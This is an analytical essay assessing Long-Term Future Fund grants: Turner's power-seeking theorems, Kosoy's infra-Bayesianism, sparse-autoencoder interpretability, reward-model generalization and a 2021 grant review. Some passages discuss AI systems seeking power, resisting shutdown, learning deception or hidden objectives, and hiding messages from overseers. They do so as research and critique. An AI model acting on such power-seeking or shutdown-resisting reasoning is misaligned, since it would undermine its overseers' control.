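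The $30,000 therefore paid for only a small part of the work on the paper. Turner posted a first version within a year of the grant, then spent several hundred hours over the following year extending the results and rewriting. He was a doctoral student with a teaching job, and would probably have written something similar without the grant, but more slowly. In 2019 he was still planning to use his understanding of power to design a better impact measure, and had never promised a theory of power, so the theorem began as a step towards what the fund thought it was supporting.

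### From perfect agents to trained ones

Turner and his co-authors acknowledged the limits of what they had proved. Their theorems assume an agent that sees the whole state of a finite world and acts optimally, whereas real systems see only part of the world and are rarely optimal. They wrote that the results "do not mathematically prove" that superintelligent AI would seek power. They also had no theorem about when an agent that gains power takes it away from others. They only conjectured that agents which care a lot about the future would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense.

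Wentworth reviewed the post about a year after it appeared. He called it excellent and thought its notion of power was basically correct, but he objected to treating the world as one indivisible state. He argued that a model without parts makes it hard to describe resources, several agents competing for them, or an agent that controls one part of the world and ignores the rest. He suggested looking for the few nearby variables that influence things far away, which is the idea behind his work on natural abstractions. In a strategy game, for instance, players fight over resources because nearly everything they could later build or destroy depends on them. Turner immediately agreed with him.

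The assumption of perfect agents was easier to drop. In the sequel, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli showed that the tendency to seek power depends on whether someone can redirect the agent by changing a setting. One of their examples is a machine with a dial numbered from 1 to 6, which chooses A if the dial is at 1 and B otherwise. It doesn't optimize anything, yet five of its six settings lead to B. A machine that always chooses A falls outside the theory. If B is instead a large set of outcomes that an agent can bring about only if it survives, then an agent that people can redirect in this way will survive under most settings.

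This covers many more kinds of agent, including some that choose badly, but it still requires a connection between the goal people set and what the system does. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), predicts power-seeking in trained systems only "insofar as learned policies optimize the reward function they were trained on".

Turner came to think that trained networks mostly don't try to maximize reward. In reinforcement learning, the method his papers are about, a network acts and receives a score, called the reward, which determines how strongly the training procedure reinforces what the network just did. It doesn't follow that the network learns to pursue a high score. An optimal policy, by contrast, gets the most reward possible by definition, so the 2021 theorem may describe agents that training never produces.

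A commenter warned Turner early on that thinking about optimal policies at all was misguided. He disagreed at the time but later called this a serious error that had made his work much less useful. In May 2023 he added a note to the top of his post calling it "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He expected the post to harm the intuitions of readers who hadn't first understood his newer view of reward.

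Turner (2024) went further in a memo, *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*. He attacked the related argument that training will probably produce deceptive systems because there are more ways to be deceptive than honest. He repeated an example in which researchers trained a network to add numbers of up to four digits, showing it 992 of the 100 million possible problems. The network learned to add, even though almost every possible way of completing the remaining answers is nonsense, and counting possibilities would therefore lead one to expect it to memorize the 992 answers and fail at everything else. Turner joked that writing two papers of irrelevant counting arguments had made him something of an expert on them, and estimated that he had misdirected thousands of hours into proving theorems about power.

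The example shows that counting possibilities is a bad way to predict what training will produce. It doesn't show that trained systems won't seek power, and Turner didn't claim that it did. He still worried about people turning AI systems into agents and giving them very large projects. The original observation seems relevant to such agents. If a company tells a capable agent to pursue some goal for months and the agent does so, money and continued operation will be useful for most of the goals the company might have chosen.

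### A philosopher's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts the mathematics but denies that it supports fears of an AI takeover. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Similarly, an agent could value its options without wanting them enough to disempower humanity. Turner and his co-authors relied mainly on conjecture to get from the claim that agents value options to the claim that they would disempower humanity for them.

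One of Thorstad's objections uses a thought experiment he calls Dreamland. Engineers replace the single "off" state with a huge network of harmless states, where the agent can only count sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, and by Turner's theorem most shuffled reward functions now favour going there. Either this is an absurdly easy solution to a supposedly grave danger, or a sensible agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are about equally worthless. Thorstad leans towards the second answer. But if an agent treats a million such states much like one, we can infer little about whether it will resist being switched off from the fact that "off" is only one state.

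The theorem's result depends on how finely the modeler divides the world into states, and the mathematics doesn't determine the right division. This is a serious problem for any argument that applies the theorem to real systems.

Thorstad also points out that the model doesn't include training, or any other way for an agent to acquire values. He imagines valuing helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Somebody could swap the two numbers on paper, but it isn't just luck that he doesn't want to rob her, and adding blackmail and murder to his options wouldn't make him more likely to commit a crime. He thinks a superintelligent system with imperfect training could still reliably learn that switching itself off is better than disempowering humanity. This part of his case is weaker. It is plausible if training gives machines decent values about as reliably as upbringing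 gives them to people, but alignment researchers disagree about whether it does.

Even so, the theorem has been widely used. Thorstad notes that most later power-seeking theorems build on Turner's model. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a preprint on why AI systems might treat human control as a disadvantage, still cites the result for optimal policies and repeats Turner's warning about trained ones, which seems about the right way to use it.

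The LTFF's money thus contributed to a correct, peer-reviewed theorem that other researchers took up, but its main author, Turner, thinks it may have made some of them think less clearly. Habryka had worried in 2019 that impact measures would draw attention away from better ideas, and Turner later made much the same complaint about his own theorems. The grant looks considerably better as a bet on Turner himself. He finished his thesis, generalized his result, and then publicly explained what was wrong with relying on it, even though this hurt his reputation somewhat.

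### Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda

Kosoy's grant was the largest in the regular round of November 2020, when the Long-Term Future Fund gave up to $355,000 to ten projects, according to its *November 2020* (2020). It was for creating a mathematical theory of artificial general intelligence and its alignment. Habryka was more excited about it than about any other grant in the round. He knew some of Kosoy's earlier work, including on quantilization, a form of mild optimization where an agent picks at random from its better options instead of always taking the best one. He had also benefited from her detailed criticism of other people's research.

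Habryka hadn't had the chance to understand Kosoy's agenda fully, so he relied mainly on references from MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and a few independent researchers to judge its worth. Not all of them considered it the most promising approach in the field, but almost all agreed that it was worth pursuing and that she should get the money. Habryka had also trusted others who liked Turner's idea, but he understood that one well enough to have doubts of his own.

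Learning theory is the branch of computer science that studies how well a program can do after seeing a given amount of data. A typical result is a regret bound, a limit on how much worse a learner does than someone who knew the relevant facts from the start. Kosoy wants such guarantees for agents that act in the world, and eventually for an agent that learns what a person wants and helps to bring it about. Ideally, engineers could use a theory like Kosoy's to build a safe agent, whereas Turner's theorem was about what perfect agents would tend to do.

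In the standard approach, a Bayesian learner starts with a list of hypotheses, gives each one a probability, and adjusts the probabilities as evidence comes in. Many of the usual guarantees need one hypothesis on the list to be true, and each hypothesis is a complete description of the learner's surroundings. But the real world contains the computer that the learner runs on, as well as people and other programs at least as complicated as the learner, so no complete description of the world would fit inside the learner.

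Kosoy and Alexander Appel's answer is infra-Bayesianism, which they began publishing on the Alignment Forum in 2020. In this theory, a hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. For example, it can specify that every second digit in a sequence is zero and leave the others open. A learner can then use what it knows about part of the world without making assumptions about the rest. It picks the action whose expected outcome is best in the worst case across the set.

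Suppose an agent can take either 40 cents for certain or a ticket that pays $1 if it rains tomorrow, and knows only that the chance of rain is between 0.3 and 0.6. A Bayesian agent that considers every chance in that range equally likely values the ticket at 45 cents and takes it. An infra-Bayesian agent values the ticket at its worst case, 30 cents, and takes the 40 cents.

That looks merely timid, but the rule has more interesting consequences if there is also a ticket that pays $1 if it *doesn't* rain. This one is worth 40 cents in the worst case, so it only ties with the certain payment. But the agent could toss a fair coin to decide which ticket to take. If the chance of rain is p, the coin toss is worth

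0.5 × p + 0.5 × (1 − p) = 0.5

whatever p is. The agent now has a guaranteed expectation of 50 cents and turns down the 40. For a Bayesian, tossing a coin never beats simply taking the better ticket. For an agent that is honest about not knowing the odds, it can be a real hedge.

### Keeping to a plan

An agent that chooses by the worst case can abandon a good plan when it gets new information, a problem economists also know. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Someone draws a ball. If it's yellow, the agent wins $1. If it isn't, the agent is told so and has to guess whether it's red or black, and wins $1 if it guesses right.

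Before the draw, the agent should plan to guess black. That plan wins with the 60 black and yellow balls, while a plan to guess red wins with the 30 red balls plus the yellow ones, of which there may be none. The agent then learns that the ball isn't yellow. If it only removes the yellow balls and looks at the worst case again, there may be no black balls, whereas red has at least a one-in-three chance. It therefore switches to red, which does worse by its original worst-case standard.

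In Kosoy and Appel's version, the agent prevents this by keeping extra records. For every possible mix, it remembers how likely the news was under that mix and what it would have won if the news had been different. An urn without black balls now counts less against guessing black, because it would have had 60 yellow balls and the agent would probably have won on one of those. With those winnings included, guessing black still wins for 60 balls in 90, while guessing red wins for only 30 in the worst case, so the agent sticks to its plan.

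The theory also covers learning. In 2024 Kosoy proved regret bounds for a gambler who repeatedly chooses among slot machines and can describe each one only by a set of distributions. The following year, she and Appel extended the approach to a wider range of repeated decisions. In terms of the example above, a gambler who doesn't know at first which machine pays a steady 40 cents and which pays like the rain ticket can learn to earn about 40 cents a round or more, even if the odds on the rain ticket keep changing within their range.

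One objection is that slot machines are very different from the systems companies are building. A large language model doesn't keep an explicit list of hypotheses, and finding the worst case in a rich set of them could take far more computation than anyone has. This objection is hard to dismiss because Turner also began with idealized agents and expected his conclusions to apply to real systems. It applies somewhat less to Kosoy's work, because a plan for building a safe agent can be sound even if today's networks work differently. But if companies continue to train networks much as they do now, somebody will have to show either that a network can approximate one of her agents or that engineers can use her guarantees to check the network.

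Outsiders also find it much harder to tell how the learning-theoretic work is going. Anyone can verify that two of three end states are reached by choosing *wait*, and a philosopher with no stake in Turner's success could find the weak points in his argument. Far fewer people can judge whether a new regret bound is an important step towards safe AI or a neat result about gambling, and many of them already know each other. Turner, for example, thanked both Kosoy and Appel for comments on his work. A fund that wanted an independent opinion on the $100,000 would probably have to pay a learning theorist from outside the field to read for several weeks, and even then would learn more about whether the proofs are right than about whether they will matter.

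## Experiments on language models done on stipends

It may take decades to tell whether Kosoy's proofs are useful, but an experiment on a language model can succeed or fail within the months a stipend covers. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues could therefore comment on some results, as well as the reasons for the grants, in their report on the LTFF's grants from May 2023 to March 2024. They must have finished it in May 2024 or later, because they mention Golden Gate Claude, a chatbot demonstration that the AI company Anthropic released that month. Linchuan Zhang wrote the comments and warned that the grants he picked were probably not typical. Four of them paid for AI research or training in it.

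| Grantee | Amount | Stated purpose | Result | Comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gabriel Mukobi | $40,680 | Tuition for a master's degree at Stanford, with research on technical tools for AI governance | Several publications and offers from four of six doctoral programmes | He graduated early, which saved the fund money |
| Joshua Clymer | $1,500 | Computing for a test of how instruction-following generalizes | A paper and a benchmark | Cheap, tractable and aimed at an obvious difficulty |
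| Logan Smith | $40,000 | Language-model tools for alignment researchers | A paper on sparse autoencoders | Among the most meaningful advances of 2023 in AI safety |
| Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid | $40,000 | Conference publication of research on steering language models | Two preprints | Probably the right decision, despite some risk |

The purpose given in Smith's heading doesn't match his result because it comes from an older grant. The fund gave him $40,000 for language-model tools in January 2022. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) list another $40,000 that September for shard theory, an account of how rewards during training shape a system's values. The fund gave him another $40,000 in October 2023 for sparse autoencoders. Smith applied again for each new topic, although the heading alone suggests that he dropped his project and did something else.

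Thiergart and MacDiarmid had already posted their main results on LessWrong, and their grant paid for work with outside writers to turn the posts into academic papers. The method, activation addition, changes what a model writes by adding a fixed set of numbers to its internal activity while it runs, without further training. The fund had already given $115,411 to a team led by Turner for work on the method. Zhang hoped that academic criticism would make alignment research more rigorous, but he worried that better steering would also make AI products more attractive and speed up their development. The grant's title mentioned publication, but when Zhang wrote, the two papers it had produced were still manuscripts that no conference or journal had published.

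The managers had more confidence in Mukobi than in his research proposals. They also thought that a master's degree was less personally taxing than independent research, because a university gives people more social support.

### Why single neurons are hard to interpret

Smith's paper belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a neural network is doing from its internal numbers. A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of these numbers, called activations, and updates the list layer by layer. A neuron is one position in some of these lists. Researchers would like to describe what each neuron responds to, but this is hard because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. For example, the same neuron might become active for both Korean text and academic citations.

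A likely reason is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. A feature is some property of the text, such as being a legal term, and the network gives each feature a direction instead of a neuron of its own. Suppose a network has only two neurons and needs three features. It can point them 120 degrees apart:

f₁ = (1, 0)
f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87)
f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The first neuron now changes whenever any of the three features is active, so nobody can interpret it by itself. If only one feature is active at a time, the two neurons' activations together show which feature it is and how strong it is. For example, (2, 0) means the first feature is active at strength 2. But if the first two features are both active at strength 1, they add up to (0.5, 0.87), which is exactly the opposite of the third feature and much harder to interpret. Superposition therefore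 needs sparse features, ones that are rarely active together.

### How a sparse autoencoder pulls features apart

An autoencoder is a small network that learns to reproduce its input. The version that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained takes a list of activations x from the language model and does two calculations:

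c = ReLU(Mx + b)
x̂ = Mᵀc

Each row of the matrix M is a direction that might be a feature, and there are usually more rows than numbers in x. The first line compares x with every direction, adds an adjustable offset b, and replaces negative results with zero. This gives c, a list of how strongly each feature is active. The second line adds the directions together at those strengths, which gives the reconstruction x̂. Nobody tells the autoencoder which features to look for. Training adjusts M and b to make this loss as small as possible:

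loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α × (sum of the strengths in c)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes active features, and the researchers choose its weight, α.

In the two-neuron example, suppose the rows of M are the three true directions and b is zero. The input (2, 0) then gives 2, −1 and −1, which become 2, 0 and 0. The reconstruction is perfect, so the loss is just the penalty, 2α. Strengths of 3, 1 and 1 would also add up to (2, 0), but their penalty would be 5α, so training favours the explanation with one feature. The autoencoder needs sparse features, as the network does, because if two features are active together, as in (0.5, 0.87), it gives each a strength of 0.5 and reconstructs only half of the input.

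Training could also lower the penalty without making anything sparser, by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller. The team prevented this by fixing the length of every row.

### What the experiments found

Cunningham and colleagues used Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small public language models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They mostly studied the residual stream, a list of numbers that each layer reads and updates. The list has 512 numbers in the smaller model and 1,024 in the larger. A training run used 5 million to 50 million of these lists and took less than an hour on one graphics processor. This made the work feasible for people on stipends, although companies also gave the team computing time and model credits.

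The team automated the check of whether people could understand the features. GPT-4 read five fragments of text that strongly activated a feature and wrote a description of the feature. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the feature's activity on ten other fragments, five that strongly activated it and five chosen at random. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activity.

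Scores for the first five features on one list were mixed. A feature for words with the letter W scored 0.55 and one for legal terms 0.19. GPT-4 described another as "actions performed by a subject or object", and it scored −0.11, so the description was worthless. The five average about 0.31. With 150 features per method, the autoencoder still did far better in the early layers than single neurons, random directions and two older statistical techniques. Its lead shrank in later layers and almost disappeared in the last one. The researchers suggested that features in later layers might be more complex, or easier to explain by their effect on the output, which GPT-4 didn't see.

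A description can fit a feature that the model never uses, so the team also intervened in the model. They gave it sentences like "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", which it should complete with "Bob". They ran it again with Vanessa in Bob's place, copied the strengths of some features from the second run into the first, and measured how close the first run's output came to the second's. They had to copy fewer sparse features to get equally close than with principal component analysis, one of the older techniques. The advantage disappeared when they set α to zero, so the sparsity penalty was responsible for it. This is better evidence than the descriptions, but it covers only one kind of sentence.

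Individual features also made sense. One was active almost only on apostrophes, and removing it mainly made the model less likely to continue with "s", as in "let's". Other apostrophe features covered "I'll" and "don't".

The autoencoders also lost a lot of information that mattered for the model's predictions. When the team replaced the activations in one layer of the smaller model with the reconstruction, its perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely options for the next word) rose from 25 to 40. The method worked less well outside the residual stream. In some layers with twice as many features as neurons, fewer than half of the features were active often enough to interpret.

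The paper ends by mentioning an "ambitious dream" in the field, which is to list every feature of a model so that researchers can guarantee it won't deceive anyone. A method that misses this much of what a small model does is far from providing that guarantee.

### Which authors had individual grants

The paper's acknowledgements list the LTFF as a supporter of Logan Riggs, who appears in the fund's records as Logan Smith and also wrote code for Turner's power-seeking paper. Robert Huben had a grant from Open Philanthropy, and the training programme MATS helped Hoagy Cunningham. Lee Sharkey, who worked at Apollo Research, is the only author the paper lists as employed by a research organization.

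The fund also recorded grants to two more authors in October 2023: $35,923 to Cunningham to draft a paper on this project and continue the research, and $7,929 to Aidan Ewart for part-time interpretability research. At least three of the five authors therefore held LTFF grants. The preprint had appeared in September, before the recorded award dates, so these two grants may have covered work already under way or mostly later work. In October 2022, the fund had given Cunningham $20,000 to work on preventing AI systems from hiding messages in representations that people think they can read.

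The paper's exact cost can't be worked out. The three grants of October 2023 add up to $83,852. Zhang wrote that the fund had paid Smith $40,000 every six months for two years, which would be four stipends, but the public tables list only three. Even on a generous estimate, the paper would have cost little by the standards of an AI company.

### Anthropic's paper a few weeks later

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues reported a very similar result in *Towards Monosemanticity* on 4 October 2023. All 24 authors worked at Anthropic. They also used a sparse autoencoder to extract interpretable features, but from a language model with only one layer.

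One of the grantees' co-authors compared the two papers in *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*. Anthropic had studied the neurons inside its model's single layer instead of the residual stream, and used separate matrices to detect features and to rebuild the activations. Both teams had followed an earlier report by Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, although the co-author didn't know how directly it had influenced Anthropic. He thought both teams were pleasantly surprised to discover each other, and counted the overlap as a kind of replication.

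The grantees can fairly claim to have published first, by a few weeks, but they can claim the basic idea only through Sharkey. Nothing suggests that Anthropic got its method from them, and more likely both papers drew on the same earlier work. A donor reading Zhang could easily think that the grantees' paper led to Anthropic's paper and Golden Gate Claude, because Zhang mentions the three in quick succession.

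Before publication, Zhang showed his comments to some people, and a senior AI safety researcher strongly objected. The researcher thought Anthropic's paper was much more valuable than the independent one because only Anthropic's had enough evidence to be worth building on. Zhang and colleagues published the objection. Zhang found it plausible but not overwhelming, and admitted that he lacked the expertise to judge.

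The researcher had a point, given the weak results in the last layer and the jump in perplexity. It was also Anthropic's paper that an outside researcher soon reproduced, in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper*. But the grantees had evidence that Anthropic lacked, because they worked on ordinary models with several layers. ICLR, a leading conference, later accepted their paper, and researchers still cite it. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026), which tries to explain features from the model's weights, cites it alongside Anthropic's. Without the grants, the field would probably have had the main result a few weeks later and the evidence from deeper models somewhat later than that.

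Anthropic's interpretability team hired Cunningham, who helped write a note on training such autoencoders for Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025). The LTFF responded to the success by making grants for this kind of research harder to get. Other funders and employers were now interested, partly because of its own grantees, and it wanted to encourage other approaches.

### From excitement to doubt

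In May 2024 Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models. For a public demonstration called Golden Gate Claude, Anthropic amplified a feature associated with the Golden Gate Bridge, and the chatbot mentioned the bridge in almost every conversation.

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, apparently by a co-author of the grantees' paper, was more critical. The bridge was a good description of that feature only when it was very active, which the commenter estimated was less than 10% of the times it was active at all. The more serious complaint was that the method found interesting features but couldn't reliably find one that researchers had chosen in advance. This is a serious weakness for safety, because a company would want to look for deception specifically, and not finding a feature for it would prove very little.

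Success was also hard to measure, because nobody knows what the true features of a language model are. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, suggested choosing a task whose relevant concepts researchers already know, building features from those concepts by hand, and comparing the autoencoder's features with the handmade ones.

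In early 2025, Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and colleagues tested whether the features were useful for building probes, simple classifiers that detect a concept from a model's activations. They chose difficult conditions, such as scarce data or wrong labels, where ready-made features ought to help most. The features occasionally beat ordinary methods on a single dataset, but adding them to a set of those methods brought no consistent improvement.

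A month later, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind reported similarly disappointing results. When it tried to detect harmful requests to a chatbot, an ordinary probe did better than one built on sparse features if the requests differed from the training examples. The team, which included Nanda, decided to make sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Its conclusion was especially persuasive because it had invested heavily in the method and had good reason to want it to work.

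Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose found a more basic problem, which is that autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points learn partly different features. In one large case, only about 30% of the features matched. Cunningham and colleagues had seen a hint of this in 2023. When they varied α, accuracy fell smoothly as sparsity increased, and no value of α stood out. They took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to divide the activations. If so, a list of features is partly a product of the method, and a complete list looks even less realistic.

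The best reply came from Kenny Peng, Rajiv Movva and colleagues later in 2025. They argued that the negative results mostly concern concepts researchers already have in mind, where someone can collect examples and train a detector directly, and that sparse autoencoders are more useful for finding concepts nobody thought to look for. An experiment at Anthropic partly supports this. Researchers there gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, partly with the help of sparse autoencoders, but they also had other tools, so it's unclear how much the autoencoders contributed.

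By 2026 the method had become a normal research tool with well-known faults. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) uses it for exploration, as Peng and colleagues recommended. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) is one of many attempts to fix the method. One fault such attempts have to deal with is absorption, in which, for example, a feature for words beginning with S fails to activate on "short" because a more specific feature activates instead. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (October 2026) distinguishes between whether the method recovers real features, whether people can understand them, and whether they are useful. The work it cites includes attempts to make models refuse harmful requests, to remove knowledge from them, and to choose better training data.

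Zhang's 2024 praise was reasonable at the time but now looks somewhat too strong. The grantees helped start a large line of research and their measurements have held up, but that research has produced fewer practical benefits than people expected in 2024.

### Easy instructions and hard ones

Clymer's $1,500 grant is one of the smallest with a documented result. The project was his first technical work in AI safety, after earlier work in community building and communications. The money paid for rented graphics processors but not for anyone's time, so it covered only part of the research's cost.

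Companies train chatbots partly with reward models, networks that learn from human judgements to score answers. This works as long as people can tell good answers from bad ones. On questions too hard for people to check, the scores depend on what the reward model learned from easier questions. It may have learned to score how well an answer follows the instruction, or something that gave similar scores during training, such as how much the answer pleases the reader.

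Clymer proposed to study this with "sandwiching", where a non-expert provides the training data and an expert checks the results. In *Generalization Analogies* (2023), he and his co-authors built 69 pairs of datasets in eight categories, then trained a reward model on one dataset in each pair and tested it on the other. For example, they could train it on everyday instructions, such as writing a healthy shopping list, and test it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly because of popular misconceptions. By default, the reward models didn't learn to judge whether an answer followed the instruction. They gave higher scores to answers that sounded like the sort of person who writes on the internet, including answers that repeated misconceptions.

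The team also tried methods that read a model's internal activations. These generalized better than standard training but still often failed to distinguish following instructions from other behaviors. The team turned the 15 most difficult pairs into a public benchmark called GENIES.

Zhang summarized the result as models failing to follow hard instructions after training on easy ones, even when they almost certainly knew the answers. That summary is a little too broad, because the experiments tested models that score answers, and difficulty was only one of the differences examined. In early 2024 Peter Hase and colleagues found that models trained on easy questions often did about as well on hard ones as models trained on hard questions. The two results are compatible if the failures come less from difficulty than from questions that have a popular wrong answer.

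When the paper came out, Clymer wrote on the Alignment Forum that he thought there was already a good deal of evidence that models favour internet-like personas. He saw the team's main contributions as testing generalization more systematically and including the newer methods for reading activations. Some inventors of those methods claimed to have found a direction inside the model that represents truth. Clymer argued that they couldn't have, because the direction stopped working on other kinds of questions.

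One of the methods Clymer criticized came from the paper "Discovering Latent Knowledge". The LTFF's grant to the team of four that Wentworth had recommended was for extending it. Thomas Larsen, the manager who evaluated that grant, had expected only slightly better monitoring of AI systems even if the project went well, so Clymer's result probably didn't surprise him much.

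## The 2021 check on the grants of 2018 and 2019

The outcomes of the grants to Wentworth, Turner, Kosoy and Smith are known largely because other researchers read and argued about their work. A donor would also want to know about grantees from the same years whose names never came up again. In June 2021 Sempere, an independent researcher who worked mainly on forecasting and philanthropy, published an attempt to find out. He looked for results from all but a few of the grants on the LTFF's November 2018 and April 2019 lists. He was surprised that neither the fund nor any of its large donors had already done this.

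### A short search for each grantee

For each grant, Sempere ran a brief search on Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum and drew what conclusions he could. He mostly didn't contact anyone, because that would have taken far more time. He and Ozzie Gooen, who had suggested the project, also wanted to see how much an outsider could learn without help.

He rated each grant on whether it had achieved the purpose given in the fund's published reasons for it, or something similarly valuable if the plan had changed. He would have preferred to measure the good done per dollar, but saw no practical way to do that across such different fields. A one-day meeting that went well could therefore get the same rating as an important theorem.

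By June 2021, every grantee had had at least two years to produce something. That is plenty of time for a workshop but not long for theoretical work. A verdict on Turner's grant then could not have considered his power-seeking paper's appearance at NeurIPS, which came later, or his statement in 2023 that its main result was practically irrelevant to alignment.

Sempere had ties to the Long-Term Future Fund. It had given him $41,337 in November 2020 for a year of independent research, so he was probably living partly on its money while he assessed its grants. The fund's managers were most interested in his work on when philanthropists should spend and when they should invest, but his plan also included forecasting research with Gooen. Gooen had received $90,000 in the two rounds under review, and EA Funds lists him as a guest manager of the fund in spring 2021.

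Sempere left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of what he called a perceived conflict of interest. He also declined to judge people whose situation he knew from private conversations, since nobody in them had expected an evaluation. These were sensible precautions, and he showed little sign of leniency toward the fund, whose success rate he called disappointing. A subtler problem is that he belonged to the same small community as the fund's managers and probably shared many of their ideas about which work was valuable.

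### The results, counted again

| Verdict | Money | Share of money | Grants | Share of grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than expected | $178,500 | 22% | 6 | 26% |
| As expected | $147,250 | 18% | 5 | 22% |
| Below hopes | $80,000 | 10% | 3 | 13% |
| Unsuccessful | $110,000 | 14% | 3 | 13% |
| Very little information | $287,900 | 36% | 6 | 26% |
| Total | $803,650 | 100% | 23 | 100% |

If a success is any grant that did at least as well as expected, there were 11. The success rate then depends on what one assumes about the six grants with very little information:

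- All six failed: 11 ÷ 23 = 48%
- Leave them out: 11 ÷ 17 = 65%
- All six succeeded: 17 ÷ 23 = 74%

Weighted by grant money instead of the number of grants, the same three calculations give 41%, 63% and 76%. Leaving out the unknown grants amounts to assuming that they succeeded about as often as the others.

The uncertainty of 26 percentage points comes from only six grants, the ones Sempere could find almost nothing about. They averaged about $48,000, compared with about $30,000 for the other 17, although in such a small group a single big grant could account for the difference. The fund spent more on these six than on the six that beat expectations.

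Sempere gave the success rate as "30 to 40%", which is lower than all the percentages above, and he didn't show his calculation. He may have divided the 11 successes by all 28 grants, including the five he hadn't judged, which gives 39% by number and 33% by money ($325,750 of $998,650). Or he may have counted only the grants that beat expectations and ignored the unknown ones, which gives 6 of 17, or 35%. If he did use all 28, his figure is too pessimistic, because it counts as failures five grants that he left unjudged because he had a connection to someone involved. If those five and the unknown grants could have gone either way, the success rate for the two rounds was between 39% (11 of 28) and 79% (22 of 28).

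The count of 28 grants also has to be reconstructed. EA Funds lists five grants for November 2018, and the fund paid 21 more in April 2019, which makes 26. The other two are probably the April recommendations that private donors funded instead of CEA. The 28 grants total $1,018,650, $20,000 more than Sempere's total. He may have left out a grant or used a different amount for one, but the gap is too small to matter for the percentages.

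Luck also limits how well these results predict the success of other grants. With 11 successes in 17 known cases, a standard 95% interval for the underlying success rate runs from about 41% to 83%, and that excludes the unknown cases.

### Whose expectations?

Several commenters had trouble with the evaluation's categories. One asked whether "than expected" referred to what the fund expected, what Sempere would have expected, or what donors usually get from such grants. Sempere agreed that this was tricky and said he had judged each grant by its own purpose.

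That answer helps only up to a point, because the managers often explained what they hoped for but rarely put a probability on it. When they did express doubts, as Habryka did about Turner's impact measures, the categories are awkward to apply. If Turner had written a competent thesis about impact measures that changed nothing in the field, he would have done what he proposed, and Habryka would have been right to doubt the idea. Sempere could reasonably have rated such a grant "as successful as expected", though few donors would call it a success.

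Another commenter thought Sempere had no reason to be disappointed. Excluding the unknown grants, six did better than expected, five did about as expected and six did worse. The commenter concluded that the fund had a realistic idea of how its grants would turn out. But Sempere reconstructed the expectations two years later from the fund's published reasons for the grants, so the balance may reflect his reading of those reasons as much as the managers' foresight.

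A more serious complaint was that the table has no row for a spectacular success. One commenter pointed out that 99% of the good done could have come from a single grant, possibly even one Sempere had rated as falling short of hopes, without changing the table. Sempere agreed, and said that ignoring total value was one of the things he liked least about the evaluation. Commenters also disagreed about whether a fund like this should want more failures or fewer.

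Someone else wanted to compare the LTFF with other funders, because readers learn little from a rate of 30 to 40% if they can't see what counted as a failure. A person who had read the private version and worked on it with Sempere replied that they hadn't meant it to help donors choose between funds.

### What it means to find nothing

Sempere could find very little from 6 of the 23 grants. Some of the grantees he followed up on had results that a search had missed, but he didn't report how many, so readers can't correct the table for them.

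A search engine was always likely to do badly with some of these grantees. In 2019 a commenter on the EA Forum noticed that most people with new LTFF grants for independent AI safety research had little or no online presence, and could think of only two exceptions, one of them Turner. A fund manager replied that few active forum writers had applied, and that the fund had found some of its grantees because one manager networked a lot among people interested in alignment.

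Another participant in the 2019 discussion had less sympathy for private research. He wrote that he would love to sit and think without doing the hard work of writing things up, but that a field makes progress only if people put their ideas into a form others can use. He made an exception for researchers who had already produced good alignment work. He has a point, since even an excellent result that is never shared can't help other researchers, though it may make the person who found it a better one.

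Sempere later argued that silence should lower one's opinion of a grant, though not all the way to failure. He expected most failed projects to fail quietly, whereas a large share of the successful ones would get a post about them. A little arithmetic shows how much depends on the size of that share. Suppose that 85% of successful grants leave something a quick search can find. The 11 successes that Sempere found would then be 85% of the real total:

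11 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 13

About two of the six unknown grants would have succeeded, for an overall success rate of about 56%. If only 70% of successes leave something to find, there would be nearly 16 successes in total, including almost five of the six unknown grants, and the rate would be 68%. Nobody has measured what share of successes leave something to find.

What a lack of visible results means almost certainly differs between kinds of work. A conference that took place usually has a web page and a few dozen people who remember it, whereas independent research on basic questions can go well for a long time without producing anything to show. Sempere mentioned this difference, and worried that marking people down for having no visible results would push them towards work that is easy to display. That would be harmful in alignment, where a funder may want someone to spend a year on a question that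 probably has no answer.

One person arguing with Sempere thought that evaluators should write that it was unclear what had happened, even when a successful project would obviously have left something public. If someone got money to write a book and there is no book, this person argued, the grantee may have been lazy, but may also have had cancer or taken an important job. Sempere replied that if a whole round of grants produced nothing visible, everyone would think less of the round, and that the same reasoning must apply, more weakly, to each grant in it.

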